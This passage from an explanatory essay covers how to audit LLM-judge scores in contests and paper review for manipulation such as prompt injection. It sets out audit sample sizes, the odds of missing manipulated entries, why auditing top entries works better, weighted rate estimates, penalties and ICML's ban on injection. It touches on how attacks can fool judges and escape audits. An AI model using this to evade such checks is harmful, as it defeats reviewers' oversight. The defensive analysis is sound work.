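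With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at one-fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Its average accuracy across all the sample sizes and audit fractions tested was 94%. But the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so these figures measure agreement with another LLM judge. An attack that fools both judges would go undetected, so an operator worried about manipulation needs labels from people or from executable tests.

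The method also works better with detailed scores than with coarse ones. An operator can use the detailed scores privately and show outsiders only a grade.

Checking an average can easily miss a few manipulated entries. If an attack adds 0.5 to each of 20 entries out of 1,000, the average rises by only 0.01. With 50 audited entries and a typical prediction error of 0.2, the uncertainty in the second term is about 0.03, which would hide the change.

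### Which entries to audit

The auditors might still come across one of the 20 manipulated entries. Each entry has a 95% chance of escaping a random 5% audit, so the chance that all 20 escape is about

0.95²⁰ = 36%

If the auditors draw 50 different entries at random, the sample will include one manipulated entry on average, but there is a 35.5% chance that it will include none. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to check about 140 entries.

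In a contest, auditing the top-ranked entries is usually a better use of the same effort. Suppose the attack lifted 12 of the 20 attacking entries into the top 50. Auditing those 50 covers all 12, and the other eight gained little from the attack. The operator can announce this rule in advance, because an attacker can avoid the audit only by staying out of the top 50.

Auditing the top 50 entries works less well when entries only have to pass a threshold. A manipulated paper may rise from a clear rejection to just above the acceptance threshold without coming near the top 50, so the audit should concentrate on entries that narrowly passed.

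Auditing only the top entries also distorts the estimated manipulation rate for the whole contest. If 12 of the 50 audited entries are manipulated, the rate looks like 24%, when it is 2% across all 1,000 entries. A mixed audit can correct this. Suppose the auditors check the top 30 entries, which include 10 manipulated ones, and 20 chosen at random from the other 970. Each random entry then represents 970 ÷ 20 = 48.5 entries. If the auditors find no manipulation among the random entries, they estimate a total of 10 manipulated entries. If they find one, they estimate 58.5. The estimate would average the true total of 20 over many audits, but any single estimate is very rough. Landesberg and Narayan use the same kind of weighting when the trusted sample is not uniform.

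Penalties matter more when the chance of being caught is low. With a random 5% audit, an attacker who cares only about the expected payoff is deterred if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, and ICML lists it under "Cascading desk rejections for peer-review abuse", which suggests that authors could have their other papers rejected too.

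All these calculations assume that auditors recognise manipulation. They may miss it if an author has only made an abstract more persuasive. Auditors can instead score each entry afresh, without seeing the judge's score, and look for large differences between the two scores. Some drop is normal among the top entries even if nobody cheated, because a few got there by luck. The operator therefore needs to know how far scores usually fall among top entries known to be honest.
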